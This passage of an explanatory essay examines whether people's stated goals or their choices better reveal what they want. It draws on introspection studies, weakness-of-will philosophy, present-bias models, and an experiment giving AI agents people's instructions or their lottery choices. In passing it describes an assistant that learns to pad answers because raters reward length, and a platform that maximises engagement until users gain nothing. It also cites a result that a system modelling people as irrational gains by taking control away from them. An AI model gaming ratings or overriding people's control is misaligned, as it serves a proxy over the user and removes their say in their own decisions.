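A speaker can be honest and still be a poor guide to what they want. Suppose Maya tells a letting agent that she wants a quiet flat, then picks one on a busy street. Psychologists have often doubted that people can report accurately on their own choices, and the agent might take this as a reason to ignore what she said. But that doubt covers at least four different claims, and each would explain her choice differently:

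- Maya doesn't know what caused her choice. The sun was out when she saw the flat, and it put her in a good mood.
- She doesn't know how much weight she gave each feature. She thinks quiet matters more to her than space, but it's the other way round.
- She doesn't know her own goal. She believes she wants quiet, but she would be miserable away from the bustle.
- She knows what she wants but can't put it into words. Her neighbours' arguments keep her awake and steady traffic doesn't, and "quiet" was the nearest word she could find.

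Her statement is wrong about what she wants only if she doesn't know her own goal. If the sunshine swayed her, she still wants quiet, and her choice is the misleading evidence. If she misjudged how much quiet matters to her, she still wants it but will give up more of it for space than she expects. If "quiet" was just the closest word she could find, the agent can ask what kind of noise she minds.

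### Explaining a choice afterwards

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge concerns why people choose what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

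Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it. For example, people might say they chose a pair of stockings for its fine knit rather than its place on a table, because the knit sounds like a better reason. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who didn't make the choice should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job application and judge the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview, and asked participants how much each fact had affected their judgements.

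Participants' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but only between −0.31 and 0.14 for the other three judgements. Observers who had never seen the application, and had only a brief description of each fact, gave much the same answers as the participants, whether those answers were right or wrong. But each correlation compares just five averages, one for each fact, so a single unusual fact could change it greatly. Averages also can't show whether any particular participant was accurate.

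Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Another objection, from *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that sceptical readings of the stockings study mistake what introspection is about. A shopper can be right that she wants the best pair even if she has no idea why the pair on the right looked best. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do, and that they may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention.

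Some of the older experiments in their review come closer to showing that people can be wrong about their own attitudes. Valins and Ray played people who feared snakes a heartbeat they believed was their own. It sped up at warnings of an electric shock but not at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but their answers to a direct question showed no drop in fear. This is weak evidence that they were wrong about how they felt, because a rating scale can easily miss a small change.

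Reports of past attitudes were less accurate. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice tended to move towards the position they had argued for, but said they had already held that opinion a week earlier. People may therefore know what they want now but wrongly believe they have always wanted it.

People can also be wrong about how they would react to a situation. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. But when they described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part, those people predicted that the presence of others wouldn't affect them.

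### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stocking study shows an effect across the group, but some shoppers might have chosen the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

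Participants noticed 13% of the switches at once. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants did no better when the two faces were less alike. Among people who noticed none of the switches, 84% thought they would have noticed such a trick.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Participants explained the switched choices with as much confidence and detail as the real ones. Some named a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had pointed to a blonde woman. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that can't have been the real ones. But others described the face they had first chosen, so the switch hadn't always erased the original preference.

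The effect extends beyond photographs. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas that people had just said they preferred. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

This doesn't mean that people generally have no idea what they want. Johansson and colleagues had roughly matched the faces for attractiveness, so many participants probably had only a slight preference. They expect that most people would have spotted the switches if told to look for them. *People confabulate with high confidence* links such confabulation to decisions that have only weak internal support. People would presumably notice if they received something very different from what they asked for.

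Choice blindness does, however, weaken the evidence an assistant might draw from people accepting what it brings. Suppose the assistant has an even chance of bringing the option someone prefers, and people always accept the right one. If they notice the wrong one only 26% of the time and otherwise accept it, their acceptance raises the probability that the assistant was right from 50% to 57%. When a preference is slight, an assistant shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as confirmation.

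### Reporting how much each feature counted

Even if Maya can't say what swayed her towards one flat, she may be able to say how much she generally cares about noise and space. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table by nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much each feature had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

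The correlation between people's reported weights and the estimated ones averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 after excluding everyone who relied on only one. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and none predicted more than 0.80.

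People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of three common shortcuts they had used, such as deciding by one feature alone. About 17% would have been correct by guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues therefore showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that participant's weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This was a harder test than the job application one, because the observers in that test saw only brief descriptions.

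The participants' advantage might come from introspection or from private memories of similar choices. A listener doesn't need to know which, because either way their reports contain information that the observers failed to get from watching. Those reports would add less to a statistical model of 100 carefully designed choices between flats, but an assistant rarely sees someone make that many.

Morris and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found less self-knowledge because they assumed everyone weighs up all the features. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did, and under the earlier assumption a person who truthfully reported a simpler method would have looked mistaken. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, add that the older methods gave noisy estimates and often required more than 100 judgements, which probably tired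 people and pushed them towards relying on one feature. That concern may also apply to the newer studies that used 100 choices. Cash and Oppenheimer's own method needs about a dozen. They found that people who knew their weights better were also more satisfied with their choices, though they call this evidence suggestive.

The task by Morris and colleagues probably made self-knowledge easier in one respect, because the table named every feature, whereas someone visiting a real flat may respond to the light or the smell without noticing. Morris and colleagues also expect people to be less accurate, or less forthcoming, when social biases affect a choice. The researchers judged people's words against weights estimated from their choices, so the studies can't identify cases in which the words were the better guide to what someone wanted.

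People's accuracy varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance. Neither self-insight questionnaires nor experience choosing homes or films predicted who would be accurate. An assistant therefore can't identify reliable speakers by asking how well they know themselves.

### When the measure is at fault

When people's stated priorities don't match their choices, a researcher may have measured the wrong thing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found signs of this in the study described in the first section, which compared people's stated priorities for AI responses with the ratings they gave. Participants first scored, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model's responses were factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held a median of six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

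Chen, Zheng and Zhu asked whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured each attribute in three ways. The last column of the table shows how many more rating points people gave for a one-standard-deviation rise in the measure when their priority for the attribute was one standard deviation higher, averaged over the seven attributes.

| Measure | How it worked for "factual" | Extra points |
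|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Twelve features combined | Weighted the features by how well they predicted which answers readers found factual | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions | Averaged how factual others found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

Stated priorities look useless by the first measure but clearly match what people reward by the last. The match was also specific, because on average it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with other people's perceptions of a different attribute. The figure for the combined features is less certain, and its differences from the other two could be due to chance.

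The text features failed mainly because most of them had little to do with what readers perceived. Longer answers seemed more factual to readers, but answers with more numbers and capitalised words hardly did. Suppose people who prioritise factual answers give 2 extra points for each standard deviation of perceived factuality. If a text feature correlates at only 0.1 with that perception and affects ratings in no other way, it will show an effect of 0.2 points. The standard error for the factuality feature was 0.28, so a researcher would probably miss this effect and might conclude that people don't know their own priorities.

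Measurement may not explain the whole difference. The perceptions are averages over many people, which makes them more reliable than a single text feature, and they describe a model's answers in general rather than the particular answer someone rated. Even so, the result shows that a weak match between words and ratings is not, by itself, evidence of poor self-knowledge. An assistant that defines a user's goals by text features can make the same mistake and treat the user as inconsistent when its own model of those goals is wrong.

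Length, which the survey never mentioned, was most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for an answer that much closer in meaning to the prompt. Suppose a user says they want factual answers, then rates long ones highly because they seem more factual. If the extra length adds no facts, the user is like Ben when he opens the wrong tin. They stated their goal correctly, but their ratings reflect a false belief about which answers serve it. An assistant that learned only from the ratings would pad its answers.

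The reasons people gave for preferring an answer also matched their perceptions of it much more closely than they matched its measurable features. People who said they chose an answer because it was helpful usually also rated it as helpful. However, they gave the reasons and the ratings at the same time, after the conversation, so they may have made one fit the other.

### What people asked for in their own words

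People's comments about length predicted how much weight they gave it in their ratings better than their general priorities did. Chen, Zheng and Zhu searched the written feedback for requests about length and found that 24% of participants had asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once and 7% for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the search rules missed roughly four in five requests. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

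However, the comments improved predictions only slightly. A general model that ignored who was rating ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information produced a larger gain. Stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. A better general model, also without personal information, added 1.11 points.

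People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the weights from each half of someone's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

Watching people therefore worked no better than asking them. Weights learned from each person's past ratings left the accuracy of the ordering essentially unchanged, at 0.02 points lower. If a user asks for short answers but has rated a few long ones highly, those ratings give an assistant little reason to overrule the request. The comparison used short sessions with models from late 2023, and a longer history might make the ratings more useful.

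### Knowing without being able to say

Some people know what they want but can't describe it. Nisbett and Wilson cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people can make fine distinctions without being able to explain what they are based on. Maya might recognise a suitable flat immediately but struggle to describe one usefully. Researchers have also studied the gap between instructions and choices by having people write instructions for AI agents that choose between lotteries.

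The agent can test how well Maya knows what she wants by showing her several pairs of flats. If she chooses consistently but can't say what her favourites have in common, she probably has a preference she can't describe, and her choices are better evidence of it than her words. If her answers change with the order in which she sees the flats, she may not have a settled preference for either her words or her choices to reveal, and the agent should stay uncertain.

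A request is much stronger evidence of what someone wants than the absence of one. Suppose users who dislike long answers complain about length in 20% of conversations, and users who don't mind them complain in 2%. A complaint then favours dislike by 10 to 1, but the absence of a complaint favours not minding by only about 1.2 to 1. An assistant should therefore take a request for brevity seriously without assuming that everyone else is happy with its long answers.

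### How much to discount each kind of report

The studies support discounting some kinds of report more than others. An observer who discounted everything Maya says by the same amount would lose good evidence from her more reliable reports.

| What Maya says | Kind of report | Discount for poor self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| "I want somewhere quiet" | Current goal | Little |
| "Please show me smaller flats" | Request about a concrete feature | Little |
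| "Quiet matters more to me than space" | Relative weight | Modest if she has compared both directly, larger if she hasn't |
| "I've always wanted to live centrally" | Past preference | Substantial if her opinion may have changed |
| "The weather would never affect my decision" | Prediction of her own reaction | Substantial |
| "I took this one because of the kitchen" | Cause of a single choice | Heavy |

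The mixture described earlier can represent these discounts. Suppose a statement would favour one of two goals by 9 to 1 if it were informative. If there is a 10% chance that the statement has nothing to do with the goal, it favours that goal by about 6 to 1. If the chance is 60%, it does so by about 2 to 1. The 10% figure might suit Maya's stated goal, and the 60% figure her explanation of a single choice. Both percentages are only examples, because none of these studies measured how often people are wrong about their own goals.

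A report that is weak evidence of why someone made a choice can still be good evidence of what they like. If Maya says she took the flat because of the kitchen, she may be wrong about what decided it, but she probably does like the kitchen. The agent would be wise to keep "quiet" among her requirements despite that remark, and to include some flats with good kitchens.

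## Weakness of will and the case for trusting stated goals

When Alice asks for toast and then eats cake, she may know what she wants, say so honestly and still not do it. Philosophers call this weakness of will. If that is why she eats the cake, her words report her goal correctly and temptation has distorted her actions, so the usual advice to believe what people do over what they say is backwards.

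### Acting against one's own judgement

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential definition of weakness of will in 1970. On his account, a person shows it if they do one thing intentionally while believing they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Alice fits the definition if she takes the cake while thinking the toast would be better. Ben doesn't fit it if he opens the coffee tin by accident, or because he thinks the tea is in it.

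Some philosophers have denied that people ever freely act against their better judgment. R. M. Hare, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), held that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something will do it if they can. On this view, if Alice says toast would be better but eats the cake, she either couldn't help herself or didn't really think toast was better. An observer who accepted this would never need to believe anyone's words over their free choices.

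The examples against Hare are fairly convincing. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of ice cream at a formal dinner, calmly and without losing control of himself. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start and tells a friend, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

Davidson thought such cases were real but puzzling, because people normally want what they judge better and do what they want more. He argued that a weak-willed person never quite finishes reasoning. They see that the reasons on balance favour one option but don't conclude that it is better, like a detective who sees that the evidence points to a suspect but won't yet name the culprit. Critics reply that Sam has clearly reached his conclusion. For an observer, this dispute matters less than the one with Hare, because on either account Sam's words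 are the better guide to what he thinks best.

### Abandoning a resolution

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton argues that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention formed partly to withstand desires the person expects to have later. Holton imagines someone who accepts all the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. This person is weak-willed if they have vowed many times to stop, but merely odd if they cheerfully admit that they have never intended to.

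Two people can hold the same beliefs about eating meat and eat the same meals, yet want different things from anyone who cooks for them. "I ought to give up meat" expresses a judgement, while "I'm giving up meat" expresses an intention, and only the intention gives the cook much reason to change the menu.

Holton also points out that temptation can corrupt the judgement itself. A person may do what they think best at the time but would have judged differently in a calmer moment. If Alice reaches the counter and says, "Actually, cake is the right choice today," her words and her action agree, but temptation may have produced both. This complicates the rule above for people who change their minds, which gave the latest evidence the most weight, because under temptation the earlier statement may be better evidence.

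Events between Alice's resolution and her choice can help an observer decide which rule applies. Ginet, reviewing Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes Holton's view that it is generally reasonable to stick to a resolution unless one learns something new. If Alice finds out that the canteen's avocados have gone off, her switch to cake is a sensible change of plan. If all that has changed is that she now sees the cake, as she expected to, her resolution is still good evidence of her goal.

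Seeing a reward can change behaviour a great deal. Holton describes experiments by Walter Mischel in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies gave up much sooner than those who couldn't, even when the visible cookies were the reward for waiting. The choice was the same in each case, so an observer who used waiting time to infer how much children value a second cookie would get different answers depending on whether the children could see the cookies.

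### A preference that reverses as the reward approaches

Economists and psychologists model this kind of temptation as present bias, an extra pull towards whatever is available now. One common version divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days:

present value = value / (1 + delay)

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates weakness of will with a choice between $100 on one day and $110 the day after.

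| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Neither |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

A month ahead, the person would sincerely say that they intend to wait the extra day for the $110, but when the day comes, they take the $100. Ordinary impatience doesn't produce this reversal. If each day's delay took 10% off a reward's value, the $110 would always be worth 99% as much as the $100, and the person would prefer the $100 no matter how far off both rewards were.

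The same rule can explain Alice's lunches without assuming she is careless. Suppose cake is worth 6 to her as she eats it, while toast is worth 2 as she eats it and another 7 the next day, when she feels better for it, so toast is worth more in total, 9 against 6. If she orders a day ahead, toast has a present value of 3.3 and cake 3, so she orders toast. At the counter, toast has a present value of 5.5 and cake 6, so with β = 1 she takes cake 62% of the time. Present bias can therefore make the worse of two options the more likely choice, which the ordinary β rule never can.

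By comparison, someone who gets only 3 from toast the next day is better off with cake and takes it 92% of the time. Nine cakes and one toast then favour the cake goal by only about 7 to 1, compared with roughly 3,000 to 1 in the first section. If Alice's request favours toast by 9 to 1, the probability that she wants toast is 56%. The earlier calculation with one temptation behind every lunch assumed that such a pull existed, whereas here it follows from when each benefit arrives. The numbers are still invented, and this version of Alice is extremely impatient, since a single day halves the value of a reward.

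### People who foresee their lapses and people who don't

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people with this bias. Naive people expect their future selves to keep to today's plan. Sophisticated people know they will want the nearer reward when it is close, and plan around that change.

In one example, a person walking to lunch prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes the shop. A naive walker takes that route, intending to reach the café, and stops for doughnuts on the way. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If no such route existed, the sophisticated walker would either go straight to a nearer doughnut shop or, if the café were attractive enough, walk past the doughnuts, correctly expecting to resist them.

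In the model, both walkers choose by the β rule, and both discount the value of each later step:

value of an action = immediate value / (1 + k × delay) + expected value of later steps

The constant k sets how strong the bias is. When naive walkers imagine a later choice, they include the delay between now and then. Sophisticated walkers reset the delay to zero, because they know they will be standing next to the doughnuts when they choose.

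Naive and sophisticated people also leave different evidence of what they want. A naive person's "I'm going to the café" predicts their behavior poorly but is a good indication of what they prefer from a distance. A sophisticated person may say much the same, and their detour to avoid temptation supports it. An observer who treated all inefficient movement as noise would miss that detour, which is the clearest sign of what the person wants.

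### Inferring preferences while allowing for temptation

Evans and colleagues turned this into an inference method. From a few walks, it estimates the value of each place to eat, what the walker believes, how strong the bias is, how noisy the choices are, and whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. If a walker heads for the café but ends up with doughnuts, the method attributes this to either very noisy choices or a naive walker. A naive walker must value the café more than the doughnuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or they would have resisted the doughnuts.

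They compared these inferences with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two walks suggesting that the walker liked the café best, then rated explanations of a third walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the long one. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier walks. They more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference, for example that the walker didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop. The method ranked the same three explanations highest. So people do recognise temptation, but they seem to want some evidence of the goal before they explain a lapse that way.

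In the most relevant test, 50 people saw a walker who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. The method gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. A version without present bias found a preference for doughnuts more likely and could explain the long route only as a mistake.

The match is less impressive than it sounds because, with 50 people, 54% could easily reflect an even split, and a share of people isn't the same as one observer's confidence. The result does show that about half the participants declined to infer the goal from the most frequent choice. It can't show that they were right, because the researchers used human judgement as the standard, and they say the field needs a better one. It also doesn't test whether to trust stated goals, because nobody in these walks says anything.

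### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from errors

The method works because Evans and colleagues told it which errors to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can replace that kind of assumption. They describe a person as a combination of values and a planner, which is whatever turns those values into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Here are two descriptions of someone who eats cake every day:

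- Alice values cake and always picks the option that serves her values best.
- Alice values toast and always picks the option that serves her values worst.

Both explanations predict that Alice will eat cake at every lunch, so watching another thousand lunches wouldn't help. Watching her in new situations wouldn't help either, because reversing both her values and the planner that turns them into actions leaves any pattern of behaviour unchanged. In fact, for any set of values, some planner would produce exactly what Alice does. So whatever an observer does on her behalf, she might have values for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

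Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity, which scientists usually use to choose between theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They prove that the reversed description is only slightly longer than the original, because it adds little more than two minus signs. They also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that some absurd descriptions, such as "Alice values nothing and behaves like this anyway" or "Alice values doing exactly what she does", are simpler than a realistic one, which needs a great deal of detail about Alice's biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this seems to affect chocolate more than wine.

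In practice, nobody believes that Alice always picks what she values least. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a reasonable mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't come from observation alone.

An observer can also make assumptions about how errors change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose badly at first and improve with practice. It proves that some methods can infer such a person's preferences, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This could help with a beginner at chess, but Alice's temptation at lunch may not weaken with practice.

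### What a statement can and can't add

Asking Alice what she wants seems an obvious way to decide between the two descriptions above. Suppose they start out equally likely. Each stays at 50% however many cakes she eats. But if she says she wants toast, and she is nine times as likely to say so if she does value toast, the probability that she values toast and chooses badly rises to 90%.

But speech is also behaviour, so it has the same problem. A person who values cake and always says the opposite of what they mean would also ask for toast. If the observer considered that as likely as honest speech, Alice's statement would leave the probability at 50%. The 9 to 1 figure includes the missing assumption that people are more likely to say they want something when they do want it. This is much easier to accept than a detailed theory of Alice's biases, and anyone who talks with her already relies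 on it.

The observer also has to assume that whatever distorts her choice of lunch doesn't distort her words in the same way. This is more plausible for a request she makes the day before than for a remark at the counter. And she has to be talking about the goal the observer is trying to infer. She can truthfully say "I want cake" about a craving and, within a minute, "I want toast" about what she would endorse on reflection.

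Armstrong and Mindermann give further reasons not to treat a person's account of themselves as final. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. So a statement can help an observer choose between broad explanations, such as temptation and a real liking for cake, but it is a poor measure of how strong the temptation is.

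### How much behaviour temptation explains

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a randomised experiment on smartphone and social media use. People who could limit their own future screen time used these services substantially less. Someone who simply enjoyed every minute would have little reason to set a restrictive limit. Temporary payments for using social media less also reduced use after the payments ended, which suggests that the use was partly habit.

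Allcott and colleagues use an economic model fitted to these results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, still puts the figure at about one-third. The participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which places them between the naive and sophisticated walkers. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, people who received the payments and limits also reported being less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate.

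The estimate of 31% depends on the model as well as the experiment. If it is roughly right, an observer who dismissed all use as weakness would be wrong about the other 69%, even though people often name this activity when asked about poor self-control. Treating all use as a sign of enjoyment would also be a serious mistake, though about a smaller share of it.

### A platform that mistakes impulse for enjoyment

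Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a system that learns only from behaviour. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. Like the host, the platform in the model wants to make people happy but misreads what they do.

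Each user has an impulsive side and a far-sighted side. After each post or video, the far-sighted side wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, however, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding whether to stay. If v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W is the value of spending the time elsewhere, then:

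expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the extra ones they view because they can't stop. A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the platform.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants to see five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform's content becomes harder to stop viewing.

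| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive side (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how many items a user views sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the content that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

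Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If nothing hooked the impulsive side and the content were interesting enough for the user to want nine items, the user would again view nine, but the benefit would be 18 instead of 6. The platform couldn't tell these cases apart by session length. Viewing can also be misleading for reasons other than impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but serve them worse.

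Asking users how many items they want to see can separate the cases. If they say five but see nine, the four extra items imply that p is 0.8. If they say nine and see nine, p is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using such surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, and then deciding how far to rely on its much larger record of behaviour. A platform could go further and base its recommendations on users' stated ideals, as researchers have done in trials. Aiming only to minimise unwanted use would be a mistake, because people who never open the platform have no unwanted use.

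In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the far-sighted side's preferences as the person's actual ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say no data can supply this kind of normative assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users can accurately judge whether a visit will be worthwhile. If real users are partly unaware of their self-control problems, they may keep coming back well after the benefit has gone.

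### When the action is wiser than the judgement

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly denies that a person's considered judgement deserves this special status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to continue. Yet she has good reasons to leave, because her talents don't suit the work and she is very unlike the students who thrive there. If she quits on impulse, she does the right thing against her own judgement. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post, quotes Arpaly's claim that following one's best judgement can be significantly irrational when acting against it would be only trivially irrational.

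Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, because she ignores her own conclusion. That may be a fair criticism of Emily, but it doesn't help an observer work out what she would endorse with full information. Her feelings responded to evidence that her deliberation left out, so an assistant that believed her stated goal and helped her to stay would be relying on the less well-informed of the two.

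People can also state ideals that are not their own. Hare thought that someone who says "I ought to" while doing the opposite may mean only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say so. This surely isn't true of everyone, but it could be of Alice. If "I should have the toast" only reports what her friends would approve of, then she isn't weak-willed when she eats cake, and a model that assumes she was tempted will discount her choice, which is good evidence of what she likes.

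A more general objection is that correcting people's choices in the name of their true preferences is paternalism. The economist Robert Sugden has questioned whether people who choose inconsistently have a coherent set of true preferences at all. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have argued that policymakers rarely know enough about people's biases to correct them. Both points apply to a system that infers goals. In the lunch calculation, a designer decided for Alice that "what Alice wants" meant the total value with no discount for delay. Someone who always puts off pleasure might be better off following their impulses.

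The stakes are higher when the system has more power to act. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system models a person as irrational and tries to maximise what it takes to be their values, it gains by taking control away from that person. They add that their mathematics cannot yet represent a person's interest in making their own decisions.

### Commitments that people choose for themselves

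Part of the reply to these objections is that people sometimes act to resist their own temptations. The walker who goes the long way round and the phone user who sets a limit both chose in line with their stated goals, and nobody overruled them. Even an observer who trusts only revealed preference has to count these choices. Setting a limit also means giving something up, as Dana did when she bought running shoes, so it is better evidence than a remark that requires no sacrifice.

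This answers the charge of paternalism only where such choices exist. It applies to an assistant that enforces a limit its user has set, but not to one that invents a limit after studying the user's habits. The absence of a commitment is also weak evidence that a person is content, since naive people don't expect to need one. The participants in the social media experiment were partly unaware of their problem, so some who would have benefited from a limit may not have wanted one.

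A commitment also doesn't prove that the judgement behind it is sound. Emily might well have signed up in advance for another year of chemistry. A private commitment is harder to explain as a wish for approval than a public one, but it can still be foolish. Holton describes someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and finds after a day that the thirst is far worse than expected. It is then reasonable to drink, and a friend who hid the water would be wrong about what that person wants.

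## Experiments that follow people's words, their choices or both

Researchers can test whether an assistant serves people better by following their words or their choices. To score the assistant, they need a measure of what people wanted, and the measure they use can largely determine the result.

Suppose many people like Alice each eat the same lunch every day, either toast or cake. For 60% of them, it is the lunch they would endorse on reflection. When asked what they want, 90% name the lunch they would endorse, and their mistakes are unrelated to what they eat. An assistant that goes by past lunches will predict every future lunch correctly, while one that goes by people's words will be right 58% of the time. If the researchers instead scored both assistants by what people would endorse, the one that goes by words would be right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

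The same habits and temptations affect past and future choices, so testing against future choices counts those habits and temptations as part of what people want. Surveys have a similar weakness. A person who exaggerates their taste for serious journalism may also, after reading a serious article, exaggerate how worthwhile it was.

### Instructions and choices about lotteries

Ellis and Huang directly compared words with choices by testing how well each predicted people's later choices. In early 2026, 267 American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. Their bonus might depend on a lottery the agent picked, so they had a reason to write carefully. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. The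 participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against those choices.

The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of new choices, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71% (p < 0.001). An agent that had no information about the person predicted 65%. Two choices from the harder problems were enough to match the instructions, but two from easy problems, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

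The instructions did worse mainly because of how people wrote them. Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, and an agent using these descriptions reached 73% accuracy. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. Written instructions can therefore carry nearly all the useful information in the choices. But Claude based its descriptions on people's choices, so they don't show that people could have written the same things unaided. The quality of the descriptions also mattered, since those written by GPT-5.4 brought its accuracy only to 71%.

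Choices had the biggest advantage over instructions for people who were inconsistent in a well-known way. Someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under the standard theory of rational choice, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the preference. Among people who never showed this pattern, instructions and choices did about equally well. The advantage of choices was about six points larger among people who showed it at all four opportunities. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences that are harder to put into words. Some of them might also call the pattern a mistake if someone pointed it out, but an agent scores higher on this measure if it repeats the pattern.

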